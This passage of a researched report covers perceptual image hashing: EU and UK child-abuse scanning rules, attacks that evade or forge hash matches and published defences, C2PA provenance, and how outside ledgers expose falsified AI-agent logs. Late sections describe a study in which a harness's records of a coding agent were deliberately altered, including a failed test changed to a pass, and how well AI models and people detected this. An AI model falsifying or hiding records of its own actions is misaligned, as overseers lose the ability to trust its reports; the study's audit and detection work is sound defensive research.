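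Yubo's much higher rates are for software that looks for new abuse images and for grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual purposes). They have no bearing on fingerprints, though critics of scanning sometimes quote such rates as if they applied to all detection.

The figures from national police are even less informative about hashes, because the Commission's tables show how many reports each country received, not how many were correct. Denmark received 10,918 in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Germany received 205,728, and its Federal Criminal Police Office considered only about 106,000 of them relevant under German criminal law. The rest were not all false matches, because a report can come from a classifier, a text message or a complaint by another user, and it can concern a picture that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. Sweden told the Commission that some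 reports didn't describe crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports could concern the same user.

The Commission concludes that the data are insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning is proportionate, but that nothing indicates it is disproportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* to making the scanning permanent on this basis. The complaint about the data is fair, because after two rounds of reporting, nobody can calculate from the official figures how often a perceptual hash matches the wrong picture.

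### The rules in the EU and the UK

EU law currently permits hash matching in private messages. The UK expects many services to use it, but mainly on content that people share publicly. EU privacy rules normally prevent a messaging service from inspecting its users' messages, but a temporary exemption allowed it for detecting child abuse. The exemption ran out in April 2026, and the EU revived it in July. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains that the new regulation is valid until 3 April 2028 and lets providers voluntarily scan content that isn't end-to-end encrypted, meaning content the provider can read.

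The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since 2022. The Commission's original proposal covered encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally excluded them. The main dispute is whether services may scan all their users voluntarily or must scan only people under suspicion, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). A sixth round of talks in late September did not resolve this (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Negotiators also have not agreed whether voluntary scanning may look for new images and grooming, which requires classifiers instead of a list of fingerprints, or whether a judge must approve detection. Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The next round of talks is due on 8 December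 2026.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Its codes of practice, which took effect in March 2025, recommend that many large services, and file-sharing services with a high risk of abuse images, use perceptual hash matching on content that people share publicly. A service can choose other measures if it can show they meet its legal duties. The codes also recommend that services check how images get onto the hash list and have people review a proportion of the matches.

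These codes don't call for services to scan private messages. The Act separately allows Ofcom to order a service to use approved technology to look for abuse images in private messages, which could mean client-side scanning if the messages are encrypted. In 2023 ministers told Parliament that Ofcom could use this power only where technically feasible. By the end of 2025, Ofcom had issued no such order.

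### The arguments over client-side scanning

Supporters of scanning cite how much it finds. Meta alone acted on 3.6 million items of abuse material from EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Hash matching detects only pictures that someone has already seen and put on a list, so it can't discover a new victim from a new picture. It can stop old pictures from circulating and lead police to people who share them, some of whom may also be abusing a child. The Commission considers the removal of millions of images and videos valuable in itself because it spares victims further harm.

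The number of children rescued through scanning is harder to establish. The Commission writes that countries identified thousands of children over the reporting period, but most of them are in Germany's figures, which also cover abuse with no connection to the internet. Austria counts only children whom police identified through NCMEC's reports. It listed six for 2024, when it received 18,276 reports.

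Supporters of scanning on the phone can point to end-to-end encryption. When a provider can't read messages on its servers, they can be checked only on the sender's and recipient's devices. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of NCMEC reports about the EU that came from chat, messaging and email services fell from about one million to 344,000. NCMEC attributes the overall drop in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

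In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson and colleagues argue that moving scanning from servers to phones changes the nature of scanning. A server checks what people have chosen to send or store with a company, while software on a phone can reach everything on it, including notes and photographs the owner never meant to share. It also searches everyone's phone without a warrant or suspicion. They accept that Apple limited its scan to photographs being uploaded to iCloud, but they say a small software change could remove that limit.

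They also consider client-side scanning less effective than server-side scanning against people trying to evade it. The company has to put at least part of the detection software on every phone, where an evader can study it. NeuralHash's extraction within about two weeks supports this. A company that scans on its own servers can keep the software private and compare patterns across millions of accounts.

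Their third objection is that the public can't see what a scanner is looking for, because nobody can publish abuse images for outsiders to check. Apple's rule about two jurisdictions would make tampering with the list harder, but allied governments could submit the same pictures, and the researchers ask what Apple would have done with matching lists from Russia and Belarus. A government could also force Apple to drop the rule. As a precedent, they cite Green Dam, a filter that China required on new computers in 2009. Its makers advertised it as a block on pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement.

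ECLAG (2025), a European coalition of child-safety groups, rejects this comparison. It likens detection technology to a metal detector, which responds only to metal. It says that more than 200 companies already use the technology and that converting it to another purpose would be extremely difficult and expensive.

Hash matching can search for whatever pictures are on its list, whereas a classifier trained only on abuse images may be limited to that kind of content. Apple stressed that NeuralHash had learned nothing about abuse images and only tests whether two pictures are the same. Meta already uses one matching service for child abuse, hate speech and criminal organisations, with a separate bank of images for each. A political cartoon was added to one of those banks by mistake.

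ECLAG's better argument is that the proposed EU law would include strong oversight. Abelson and colleagues agree that the law would be the only protection left, but they consider this far too weak for software on every phone. The published record can't settle the disagreement. Many years of server scanning have produced documented errors but, in the sources here, no proven case of a government secretly adding political pictures to a list of abuse images. Because the lists are secret, such a case could easily go unnoticed.

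### Comparing a scanner with an agent's log

The problem with the cartoon could also arise in an agent's log, because each entry pairs a fingerprint with a description that a person or program supplied. Suppose the expenses log wrongly records that a receipt came directly from the restaurant's billing system, when the employee uploaded a photograph of it. The photograph will match the fingerprint, and a careless auditor may take the match as confirmation of the whole entry, although it confirms only which picture the entry refers to.

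NeuralHash's extraction also matters for agents, because it means a firm can't rely on keeping a perceptual hash secret if its app computes the hash on employees' phones.

The published error rates, however, don't apply to disputes like the one over the restaurant bill. Google's 0.54% comes from software comparing a large stream of pictures with a list. The restaurant dispute concerns a single entry, and the main danger is that one side has deliberately produced a misleading match.

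Matching should also be more tolerant of edits in a scanner than in a log. If someone crops an abuse image or paints over a corner, it is still an abuse image, and a scanner should match it. In a log, the same tolerance lets an altered receipt pass as the original.

The most important difference is how much a human reviewer can determine from the picture alone. Apple's reviewer would have had to decide whether a picture showed child abuse, which is usually possible. If the client produces a receipt for 48 dollars that matches the logged perceptual hash, an auditor cannot tell by looking at it whether the agent received that receipt or a nearly identical one for 480. The auditor would need the picture the agent received, which the firm has deleted.

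Apple's other safeguards also depended on having more evidence than a single fingerprint. The threshold of 30 matches made a few accidental matches harmless, and the second hash worked because the server had a small copy of each picture. An expenses log has only one fingerprint per receipt and no picture to check again.

Missed matches also do more harm in a log than in a scanner. A scanner that fails to recognise one cropped picture may still catch the next one from the same collection. But an honest employee whose only surviving copy is cropped loses his evidence if that copy no longer matches the fingerprint in the log.

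Even scanning companies can correct their mistakes only while they still have the material. Google told the Commission that it keeps detected abuse images for at most 12 months. Meta and LinkedIn reported the same limit for 2024, and Meta keeps data on appeals for 195 days. Meta could restore the Colombian cartoon a month after removing it because it still had the post, whereas the firm had deleted the receipt long before the client complained.

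## Attempts to make perceptual fingerprints resist attack

An attacker can evade or forge a perceptual match because he can predict, or discover by trial, how small changes to a picture will alter its fingerprint. Some published defences make the fingerprint less sensitive to these changes. Others add randomness or a secret key so that he can't tell what effect a change will have.

### Bits that are harder to flip

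In pHash and PDQ, each bit records whether one DCT coefficient is above a threshold. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues trace the weakness of these hashes to coefficients very close to the threshold, where a tiny change to the image flips the bit. Their fix, which takes fewer than ten lines of code, multiplies the vector of coefficients by a random matrix before computing the bits. The matrix rotates the vector without changing its length.

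Suppose a picture has only two coefficients, 100 and 1, and each fingerprint bit records whether a coefficient is above 0. An attacker can flip the second bit with a change of just over 1. Rotating the coefficients by 45 degrees makes them about 71 and 70, so flipping either bit then takes a change of at least 70.

The altered hashes resisted one white-box and one black-box attack better than the originals did, but they have no provable guarantee. The defence also makes the hash less sensitive to small differences. In the example, a second picture with coefficients 100 and −1 originally had a different code from the first, but after the rotation both have the same code, because the small coefficient no longer decides any bit. If a changed digit on a receipt affects only small coefficients, the altered hash is even less likely than the original to change.

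### CertPHash and provable limits

Developers of learned hashes can add attacked pictures to the training data, a method called adversarial training. *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) applies it to DINOv2. Adversarial training helps against attacks like those in the training data, but it does not show that the hash will resist others.

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ in a way that lets software prove that no small change evades a match. For a given picture, the software starts with the range of values each pixel could have after an attack, then calculates the resulting range of every number inside the network, layer by layer, up to the hash.

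In the researchers' toy example, an input lies between −1 and 2, and three layers multiply it by 2, 3 and 4. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with 0. The range is −2 to 4 after the first multiplication, 0 to 12 after the second and 0 to 48 after the third. If every hash in the final range matches the original, no attack within the starting range can succeed. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the values that can occur, so most networks fail this test even when no attack exists. CertPHash trains its network to keep the ranges narrow.

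The starting range let each pixel change by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Within that limit, the software certified that evasion was impossible for all 10,000 test photographs, which the researchers had shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. With adversarial training alone, it certified only 0.01% of them.

Ruling out forged matches is harder, because the software must work backwards from a hash to all the images that might produce it. Yang and colleagues managed this only for small images of handwritten digits. They certified 95% of these, and the proof covers only matches among the test images.

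They also ran white-box attacks without the 8-level limit. Evasion succeeded for 1% of photographs, compared with 89% for a network without the special training. Forged matches succeeded for 19%, compared with 90%, and changed pixels by up to about 25 levels. Training took almost six hours instead of just over one, but computing a hash takes no longer than before.

CertPHash loses no accuracy by the researchers' own measure, ROC-AUC, which is the probability that two versions of one picture score as more alike than two different pictures. It averaged 0.98 over 16 kinds of ordinary edit, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for PhotoDNA. These figures are for a version trained to withstand changes of only 1 level, and training for larger changes slightly increased false matches. ROC-AUC is also a poor guide to how many unrelated pictures match at a particular threshold. The researchers set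 PDQ's threshold at 90 of 256 bits, nearly three times the usual 31, which makes evasion easier to rule out but accidental matches more likely.

### Protecting an existing hash without retraining

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, describe a method for learned hashes already in use. It has two parts:

- **Hardening.** Before an image is published, software alters it slightly so that later copies will match it by a wider margin.
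- **Smoothing.** When someone submits a picture for comparison, the software adds random noise to both pictures and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict.

The researchers tested each of eight hashes on 300 pairs of pictures. Their white-box attackers knew the hash, the threshold and the defence. On average, the defence reduced white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% and black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. White-box attacks succeeded for 0.09% of pairs when the changes averaged about 11 levels, 4.6% at 26 levels and 31% at 52 levels, though a 52-level change badly degrades the picture. The researchers call the attacks adaptive but don't say whether the white-box attacker accounted for the random noise when choosing changes. The query detectors described earlier also looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

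The table shows five of the eight hashes. "Edited copies missed" covers mild ordinary edits, such as a crop that keeps 90% of each side or a rotation of 2 degrees.

| Hash | White-box evasion, before and after | Edited copies missed, before and after | Unrelated pairs matched, with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralHash | 100%, 20.6% | 0%, 7.7% | 0% |
| DINOHash | 100%, 14.0% | 0.5%, 2.8% | 0% |
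| SSCD | 100%, 3.3% | 0.5%, 23.6% | 0% |
| CertPHash imitating PhotoDNA | 94.2%, 0% | 0.8%, 0.3% | 5.7% |
| CertPHash imitating PDQ | 94.7%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |

The high evasion rates for CertPHash before the defence don't contradict its certificate, because these attackers made larger changes than the certificate covers. The false matches in the last column are more worrying. The PDQ version of CertPHash matched every unrelated pair, like a hash that gives every picture the same code. Such a hash is impossible to evade but useless. Yang and colleagues had reported results for that version only on handwritten digits, so it may never have suited photographs. But the PhotoDNA version, which they trained on photographs, also matched about 1 unrelated pair in 17. At that rate, a search of 1,000 stored receipts would return nearly 60 wrong ones. The zeros for the other hashes come from 2,000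 pairs each, too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Sun and colleagues also prove that no change to the submitted picture can evade a match if its size is below about 0.3. They measure size as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Their test pictures have 786,432 colour values, and changing just 1% of them by a single level out of 255 would exceed the limit, as would turning one black pixel white. The limit was almost the same for all eight hashes because 5,000 noisy comparisons can't establish a limit above 0.2993 at the noise level used, even if every comparison is a match.

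Comparing one pair this way requires hashing more than 10,000 noisy pictures. At the speed Kazempourradi and colleagues measured for SSCD, this would take nearly half a minute.

The method also suits a publisher much better than an agent log. Smoothing adds noise to the reference picture, so the firm would have to keep the receipt or store the fingerprints of thousands of noisy copies in advance. Hardening works only if the attacker never has the unaltered picture, but here the employee took the photograph himself. Without hardening, white-box evasion still succeeded for 44% of pairs on average. With some hashes, hardening also visibly changed the texture of the pictures, which would be awkward for a document meant to serve as evidence.

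### Random changes to the hash

Madden and colleagues propose a simpler use of randomness, in which the software flips a random 10% of the bits in each hash it gives out. In black-box tests, this reduced the best evasion rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. The researchers repeated their earlier attacks and didn't try any designed for the new defence.

Flipping bits also makes honest copies harder to match. Ten per cent of a PDQ hash is about 26 bits, and two hashes usually count as a match if they differ by no more than 31. If the firm flipped bits in the logged hash and compared it with an exact hash of the client's copy, ordinary compression could change only a few more bits before the match failed. If the software flipped bits in both hashes, even the hashes of two identical files would differ by about 46 bits and wouldn't match.

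Nor does the defence affect an employee who runs PDQ on his own laptop, because he can compute the exact hash.

### Fingerprints with a secret key

Nobody can compute a keyed fingerprint without a secret key. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested one made from the 384 numbers of a DINOv2 descriptor. The software uses the key to choose 256 random directions and stores one bit for each, recording whether the descriptor points toward that direction or away from it. Someone who uses the wrong key gets unrelated bits. With the same key, if the angle between two descriptors is θ degrees, each bit differs with probability θ/180. Two copies of a picture whose descriptors are 10 degrees apart therefore differ in about 14 bits, and two pictures whose descriptors are 90 degrees apart differ in about 128.

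The keyed version takes 32 bytes instead of 1,536. At the benchmark's strict threshold, it detected 51.9% of altered copies, compared with 61.2% for the full descriptor.

The key did not prevent evasion. A white-box attacker evaded the keyed fingerprint for every picture with changes of at most 2 levels. The pictures altered to mislead DINOv2 and two other public networks also evaded every DINOv2 variant, apparently including the keyed one. The key gives so little protection here because the network that produces the descriptor is public, and only the conversion to bits is secret. By the formula for the angle, a change that turns the descriptor far enough will flip many bits whatever the key is.

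The same reasoning applies to forgery. An employee who still has his receipt can compute its descriptor and alter another picture until the two descriptors are close, which should produce a match under any key. The key mainly hinders an outsider who has read the log entry but never had the photograph, because he doesn't know which descriptor to match.

### What a stored fingerprint gives away

A key is more useful for keeping the picture private. Perceptual fingerprints preserve some of a picture's appearance, so a neural network can learn to reconstruct a rough picture from a fingerprint, a process called inversion. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained such networks on the fingerprints of about 100,000 product photographs, then reconstructed thumbnails of 5,000 others. The thumbnails made from ordinary learned descriptors showed recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. The researchers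 then used each thumbnail to search for its original among the 5,000.

| Fingerprint | Thumbnails that led to the right picture |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| DINOv2, small version | 1.7% |
| SSCD | 0.9% |
| Keyed fingerprint, right key | 0.8% |
| PDQ | 0.2% |
| Keyed fingerprint, wrong key | 0.0% |
| Guessing | 0.02% |

These rates are low, but most are far above chance. With the wrong key, the network produced only an average product picture. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the keyed version is safe from every attacker. They advise services to keep raw descriptors on their own servers and publish only keyed or otherwise opaque identifiers.

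Madden and colleagues are less worried about disclosure. They tried to invert PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash for handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of photographs. They had some success with digits and faces, but only from PhotoDNA's longer hashes, and the reconstructed faces were too poor to identify anyone. Inversion failed for the varied photographs. They conclude that these hashes protect privacy well enough, but an earlier version of the paper, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), warned that attackers can reconstruct original images from the hashes.

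Their explanation for the mixed results is that digits look much like one another, as do faces, so the network can fill in the common structure and needs only a few details from the hash. Receipts and web forms also have a common structure, but a thumbnail 64 pixels wide couldn't reveal the total on a receipt, because a digit 40 pixels high in the original photograph would be less than one pixel high in the thumbnail. The thumbnail might reveal that the agent had read a receipt rather than, say, a medical form.

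An outsider can often learn more by guessing a file and checking whether its fingerprint matches, as with unsalted SHA-256 hashes. PDQ makes this easier because the outsider no longer needs the exact file, and a recompressed copy may be enough. A secret key prevents this kind of search.

### The same key shuts out the verifier

Suppose the firm logs a keyed fingerprint and the client wants to check his copy of the receipt. He can send it to the firm, but then he has to trust the firm's answer. If the firm gives him the key, he can run the comparison himself, but he can also alter a picture repeatedly and see after each change how close its fingerprint is to the logged one. With a perceptual hash, anyone who can check matches privately can also use those checks to work toward a forgery. SHA-256 doesn't have this problem, because checking more files brings him no closer to finding a second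 one that matches.

A separate key for each log entry would limit the damage, because disclosing one key would leave the other entries protected. The firm must also commit to each key in advance, for example by logging a cryptographic hash of the key. Otherwise, it could search during a dispute for a key that makes a picture of its choice match the logged bits.

Random noise causes a milder form of the same difficulty. Two experts who both use smoothing correctly may get different verdicts on a pair of pictures close to the threshold.

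### Hash functions with a proof

Cryptographers have instead started with a guarantee and looked for a function that provides it. A property-preserving hash function compresses inputs so that someone can answer a particular question about two of them from their hashes alone. The function is adversarially robust if an attacker who knows it can't find a pair of inputs whose hashes give the wrong answer.

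*Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs a property-preserving hash function for Hamming distance. Two of its hashes are enough to determine whether their inputs differ in fewer than *t* bits. The paper also proves a minimum size for any such hash, and its own hashes are not much larger than that minimum.

The function must give wrong results for some inputs. If a hash gave the correct result for every possible second file, those results would identify the first file completely, so the hash couldn't be shorter than the file. The construction instead guarantees that nobody can find those inputs with feasible computation, much as with collisions in SHA-256. This guarantee assumes that certain problems in lattice cryptography are hard. The November 2026 results discussed earlier concern lattices with special structure,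 and someone would have to check whether they affect this construction.

This is a much stronger guarantee than any perceptual hash offers, but Hamming distance is a poor measure of how alike two pictures look. The decoded receipt photograph, at 3,024 by 4,032 pixels, has about 290 million bits. Erasing the last digit of 480 changes about 300 pixels, or at most 7,200 bits. Brightening the whole photograph by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, changes roughly 70 million bits. If *t* is large enough for the brighter copy to be accepted, the altered receipt will be accepted too.

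*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) brings this work closer to handling images. Its function uses a version of the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences between pixel values. The function protects against only one of the two kinds of wrong answer, and there is no proof that the hash hides its input. A robust function for ordinary Euclidean distance was still an open problem. The ℓ1 distance also ranks the two receipts in the wrong order, because erasing the digit changes the total by about 180,000 levels while the invisible brightening changes it by more than 36 million.

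Applying one of these functions to PDQ hashes instead of pixels wouldn't help either. The proof would then cover only the comparison between two PDQ hashes, which anyone can already do correctly. The attacks exploit the earlier step of computing the hash from the picture.

### What a certificate for small changes is worth

The certificates for CertPHash and for the smoothing method also measure change pixel by pixel and don't cover cropping or rotation, so someone could still evade a match by trimming the edges of the picture. CertPHash handled such edits fairly well in its own tests, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 after a crop to half the width and height, but those results don't guarantee that it will withstand an attack. The smoothing and hardening that strengthened SSCD against small changes made it worse at recognising cropped and rotated copies, which would be a bad trade for receipts that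 a phone app has trimmed and straightened.

A certificate can still make a mismatch more informative. Suppose the client's copy looks the same as the firm's backup but doesn't match the logged fingerprint. With an ordinary learned hash, an alteration too small to see could be the cause. If the firm had certified the original with CertPHash, the mismatch would prove that, once shrunk, the two pictures differ by more than 8 levels somewhere. An expert could then look for a crop, a rotation or a visible edit. Each certificate covers only one picture, so the firm would have to run the proving software and record the result before deleting the photograph.

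In the dispute over 48 or 480 dollars, however, the certificate can make the truth harder to establish. CertPHash's tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, each pixel would average about 3,000 pixels of the receipt photograph. Erasing a zero 40 pixels high in the photograph would brighten one pixel of the small picture by about 20 levels, which is outside the certified limit, so the altered receipt might or might not match. If the zero were half as high, the change would be about 5 levels, within the limit, and the certificate would guarantee that the receipt for 48 dollars matches the fingerprint of the one for 480.

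## Combining fingerprints with stored originals and independent witnesses

A stronger hash function won't settle a dispute over one digit on a receipt if only recompressed copies survive. Published designs therefore use each kind of fingerprint for a limited purpose and get the rest of the evidence from a stored original or from a record that another party keeps.

### Hard and soft bindings in C2PA

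C2PA, the standard for signed records of where media come from, calls each record a manifest. A standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties it to the exact file. It can also contain any number of soft bindings, which are perceptual fingerprints or invisible watermarks that help software recognise other copies of the picture.

According to the C2PA specification, a soft binding "shall not be used as a hard binding", and Kazempourradi and colleagues confirm that version 2.4 keeps this rule. Without it, a manifest for the 480-dollar receipt could also pass as valid for a copy with the zero erased.

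When a social network has stripped the manifest from an upload, a program can compute the copy's fingerprint or read its watermark, then use it to search a repository of manifests through the standard Soft Binding Resolution API. The manifest it finds belongs to the original file, so the hard binding will normally fail on a recompressed copy. The user learns the original's history but still has to check whether the copy shows the same thing. A manifest can include a thumbnail for comparison, but it is usually too small to show a single digit on a receipt.

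In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that only one of the fingerprints, ISCC, is an open standard for several kinds of media. Most of the others are proprietary services, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs the comparison.

A valid hard binding doesn't mean that the signer vouches for everything in the file. Cameras often store the time and place of a photograph, and C2PA advises software to include these details in the hash, which reveals later changes to them. But the signer takes responsibility for the location only by repeating it in a signed statement. The standard may also have deeper problems, since researchers who analysed its protocols with formal methods concluded that the current specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals.

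### Can a manifest name what an AI model read?

A manifest can list other files as "ingredients" of the picture or document it describes. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for C2PA, an ingredient is the file's parent, one of its components, or an input to a process such as an AI model.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4 of its specification, shows how to record an AI system's inputs, with a separate entry for each prompt, reference image or group of settings. The software can embed a prompt's text along with its SHA-256 hash. If a reference image has its own manifest, the entry contains hashes of that manifest and its signature.

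However, the input must have led to "the creation or modification of this asset", meaning the file that the manifest describes. An expenses agent that reads a photo of a receipt and pays the employee creates no such file. If it also wrote a PDF expense report, the report's manifest could name the photo as an input. C2PA can therefore record what went into an AI-generated picture or document, but it isn't a general log of what an agent read.

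The white paper offers guidance and doesn't oblige anyone to list every input. The firm's own software would sign the report's manifest, so the list of inputs would be the firm's account of what the model received. Anyone who receives the report also receives any prompt embedded in it, which is why C2PA warns that an embedded prompt may expose personal data.

### Microsoft's study and reversal attacks

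*Media Integrity and Authentication*, published by Microsoft researchers in January 2026, compares signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprints as routes to "high-confidence validation", which it defines as verifying claims about an item's origin and changes with certainty under defined conditions. It accepts a valid C2PA manifest or a watermark that leads to one, but not a fingerprint.

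Microsoft rules out fingerprinting for this purpose and adds that it becomes expensive at scale, but considers it valuable for manual forensics, in which an investigator closely examines a high-risk case. The company helped found C2PA and has an interest in recommending it, but the attack studies by other groups support its judgement of fingerprints. A disputed receipt suits manual work because an expert has only a few pictures to compare.

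The study also examines what it calls reversal attacks, which make true content look false or false content look true. Some of these deceive people without breaking cryptography. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to tidy a corner of a picture of a genuine 48-dollar receipt, and the tool correctly labels the picture as modified by AI. Anyone who sees only the label may dismiss the receipt as a fake. In the opposite case, a doctored receipt has a valid signature from an insecure camera app, and people take the signature as proof that the total is correct.

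To reduce the confusion, Microsoft's researchers recommend showing which parts of a picture were edited and, if possible, thumbnails of the files that went into it. They would show the public only high-confidence results but let forensic investigators see the weaker signals too. An auditor reading an agent's log would likewise need the distance, the threshold and the two pictures to judge how much a match proves, because the label "perceptual match" can mislead on its own.

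### Watermarks and fingerprints together

A watermark and a fingerprint fail in different circumstances. Someone has to embed a watermark before the picture circulates, and an attacker may be able to remove it. A fingerprint works on any picture, but each search of a large archive may return the wrong picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied both methods to the same altered copies in their benchmark, and at least one method succeeded for 69% of the image copies. Fingerprints did better on sound recordings, and watermarks on video.

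Both methods therefore failed on nearly a third of the image copies. The researchers tested watermarks mainly against ordinary processing, such as compression and cropping, and don't present the results as a measure of security. They cite a proof that attackers can remove invisible watermarks of this kind by regenerating the picture with software.

Watermark detectors also make mistakes. In every version of the TrustMark method, the built-in detector reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise checking for the particular watermark one expects rather than for any watermark.

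Adding a watermark to a picture changes its SHA-256 hash and often breaks a match with its ISCC code. A system that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore add the watermark first and then fingerprint the marked picture.

The expenses agent receives a photograph with no watermark. The firm could add one to the copy it returns to the employee, so that it could trace later copies to the right log entry. The firm would then have to log hashes of both versions. But a watermark that survives ordinary edits may also survive a changed digit, so it can help the firm find the entry but doesn't confirm that the total is unchanged.

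### Entries that nobody wrote

None of these methods helps if the record was false or incomplete from the start. Hash chains and signatures protect the integrity of existing entries but can't show that every event has an entry. Financial auditors call this property completeness and test for it separately. They take outside documents, such as confirmations from third parties, and check that each one appears in the company's books.

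A signature also verifies when the firm's software has hashed the wrong picture. Msebenzi (2026) writes in *The evidence.\* Family*, an Internet-Draft for signed records of agent actions, that later changes to a signed field are detectable but "dishonesty at signing time is not".

Publishing a digest of the log doesn't remove this limit. Msebenzi lets operators record the latest link of a chain in a public log, which would expose a second, conflicting version of the chain. But the draft forbids them from calling such a record "third-party attested", because the public log stores whatever it receives and contains no independent information about the action.

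Zhao uses an invented case about a firm's email agent to show what independent records add. The firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. An auditor can compare logs from the agent, the server that issues approvals and the gateway that delivers the mail.

A hash is much better evidence when two systems under separate control record the same value. For one email, the approval server recorded a person's consent for a particular recipient and attachment hash. Four seconds later, the gateway delivered an attachment to that recipient, and the hash it had computed itself matched the approved one.

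Elsewhere in the case, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the gateway shows four. The chain has no gap because the agent's software never wrote an entry for the fourth. The auditor still can't say that the agent sent it, since a person may have used the same account. Such sharing could easily happen in practice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys.

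Zhao also shows that refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One uploaded photograph with no log entry would disprove the firm's claim that it logs every upload. To support the claim, the firm would need an outside record that would have revealed any upload missing from the log.

### A ledger that the agent's software doesn't write

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outside record helps. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They then added a hash chain to one coding agent's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the harness revealed the falsehood every time.

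The ledger records events at two points that the harness can't avoid. One program logs everything that passes between the harness and the model. Others log each process that the agent starts and each file that changes. Comparing these logs with the harness's record reveals omissions, additions and altered text.

Records can also omit replies when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, requested another, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem or one other left replies out of the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Dai and colleagues noticed the omissions only because they had the ledger.

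Close reading was a poor way to detect alterations. The researchers made one careful change in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a group of people to identify the altered records.

| Who or what checked the record | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
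| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from a separate set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules in advance. In 15 of those 84 unaltered records, the comparison found replies that SWE-agent really had dropped, which don't count as mistakes. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, until the researchers added more exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write.

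One experiment closely resembles swapping a photograph on arrival. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set the software to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of messages to the model then matched the harness's record because both contained the false pass. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to alter. Similarly, if the firm's software replaced a 48-dollar photograph with a 480-dollar one before the model saw it, a log of what the model received would match the firm's record, and only a separate record of the upload would expose the swap.

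The operator of the ledger could rewrite it, but the model provider may hold a copy of the calls that the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 calls from a set of runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte.

These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the records were mostly text. Nobody has reported a similar test with photographs. Comparing hashes of pictures should be simpler than comparing text, if both writers hash the same version.

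### Receipts signed by the services an agent uses

A service that an agent calls can also act as a witness. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a short record of each call, including SHA-256 hashes of what it received and returned. The operator never holds the signing key, whereas in Basu's tool receipts the agent's own software does the signing, so they offer no protection against a dishonest operator.

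The service encrypts each record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that independent witnesses co-sign. Encryption prevents outsiders from guessing a short payment instruction and confirming the guess against its hash. Figuera measured a small overhead of about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and 467 bytes per record.

Such a record proves different things depending on which service signs it. A bank could confirm that the agent told it to pay 480 dollars, but it never saw the photograph. If the agent fetched the bill from the restaurant's billing system, that system could sign a hash of the bill it sent. A model provider could sign hashes of the whole request, including the photograph, and of the model's answer. This would be the most useful record in the dispute, though someone would still need the full request to check its hash.

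Figuera is open about the limits:

- If the agent never calls a service, there is no record, and the owner can't distinguish inactivity from activity elsewhere.
- A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false record.
- A public log can return ten valid records and withhold ten others. Its proofs show that a record is in the log, not that the search returned them all.
- In May 2026, no service issued these records, and services had no obvious reason to start.

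Sello protects an agent's owner against whoever runs the agent, but in the expenses dispute the firm is both owner and operator. The client would have to ask the firm to decrypt the records and rely on it to hand over those unfavourable to the firm.

### Hardware attestation

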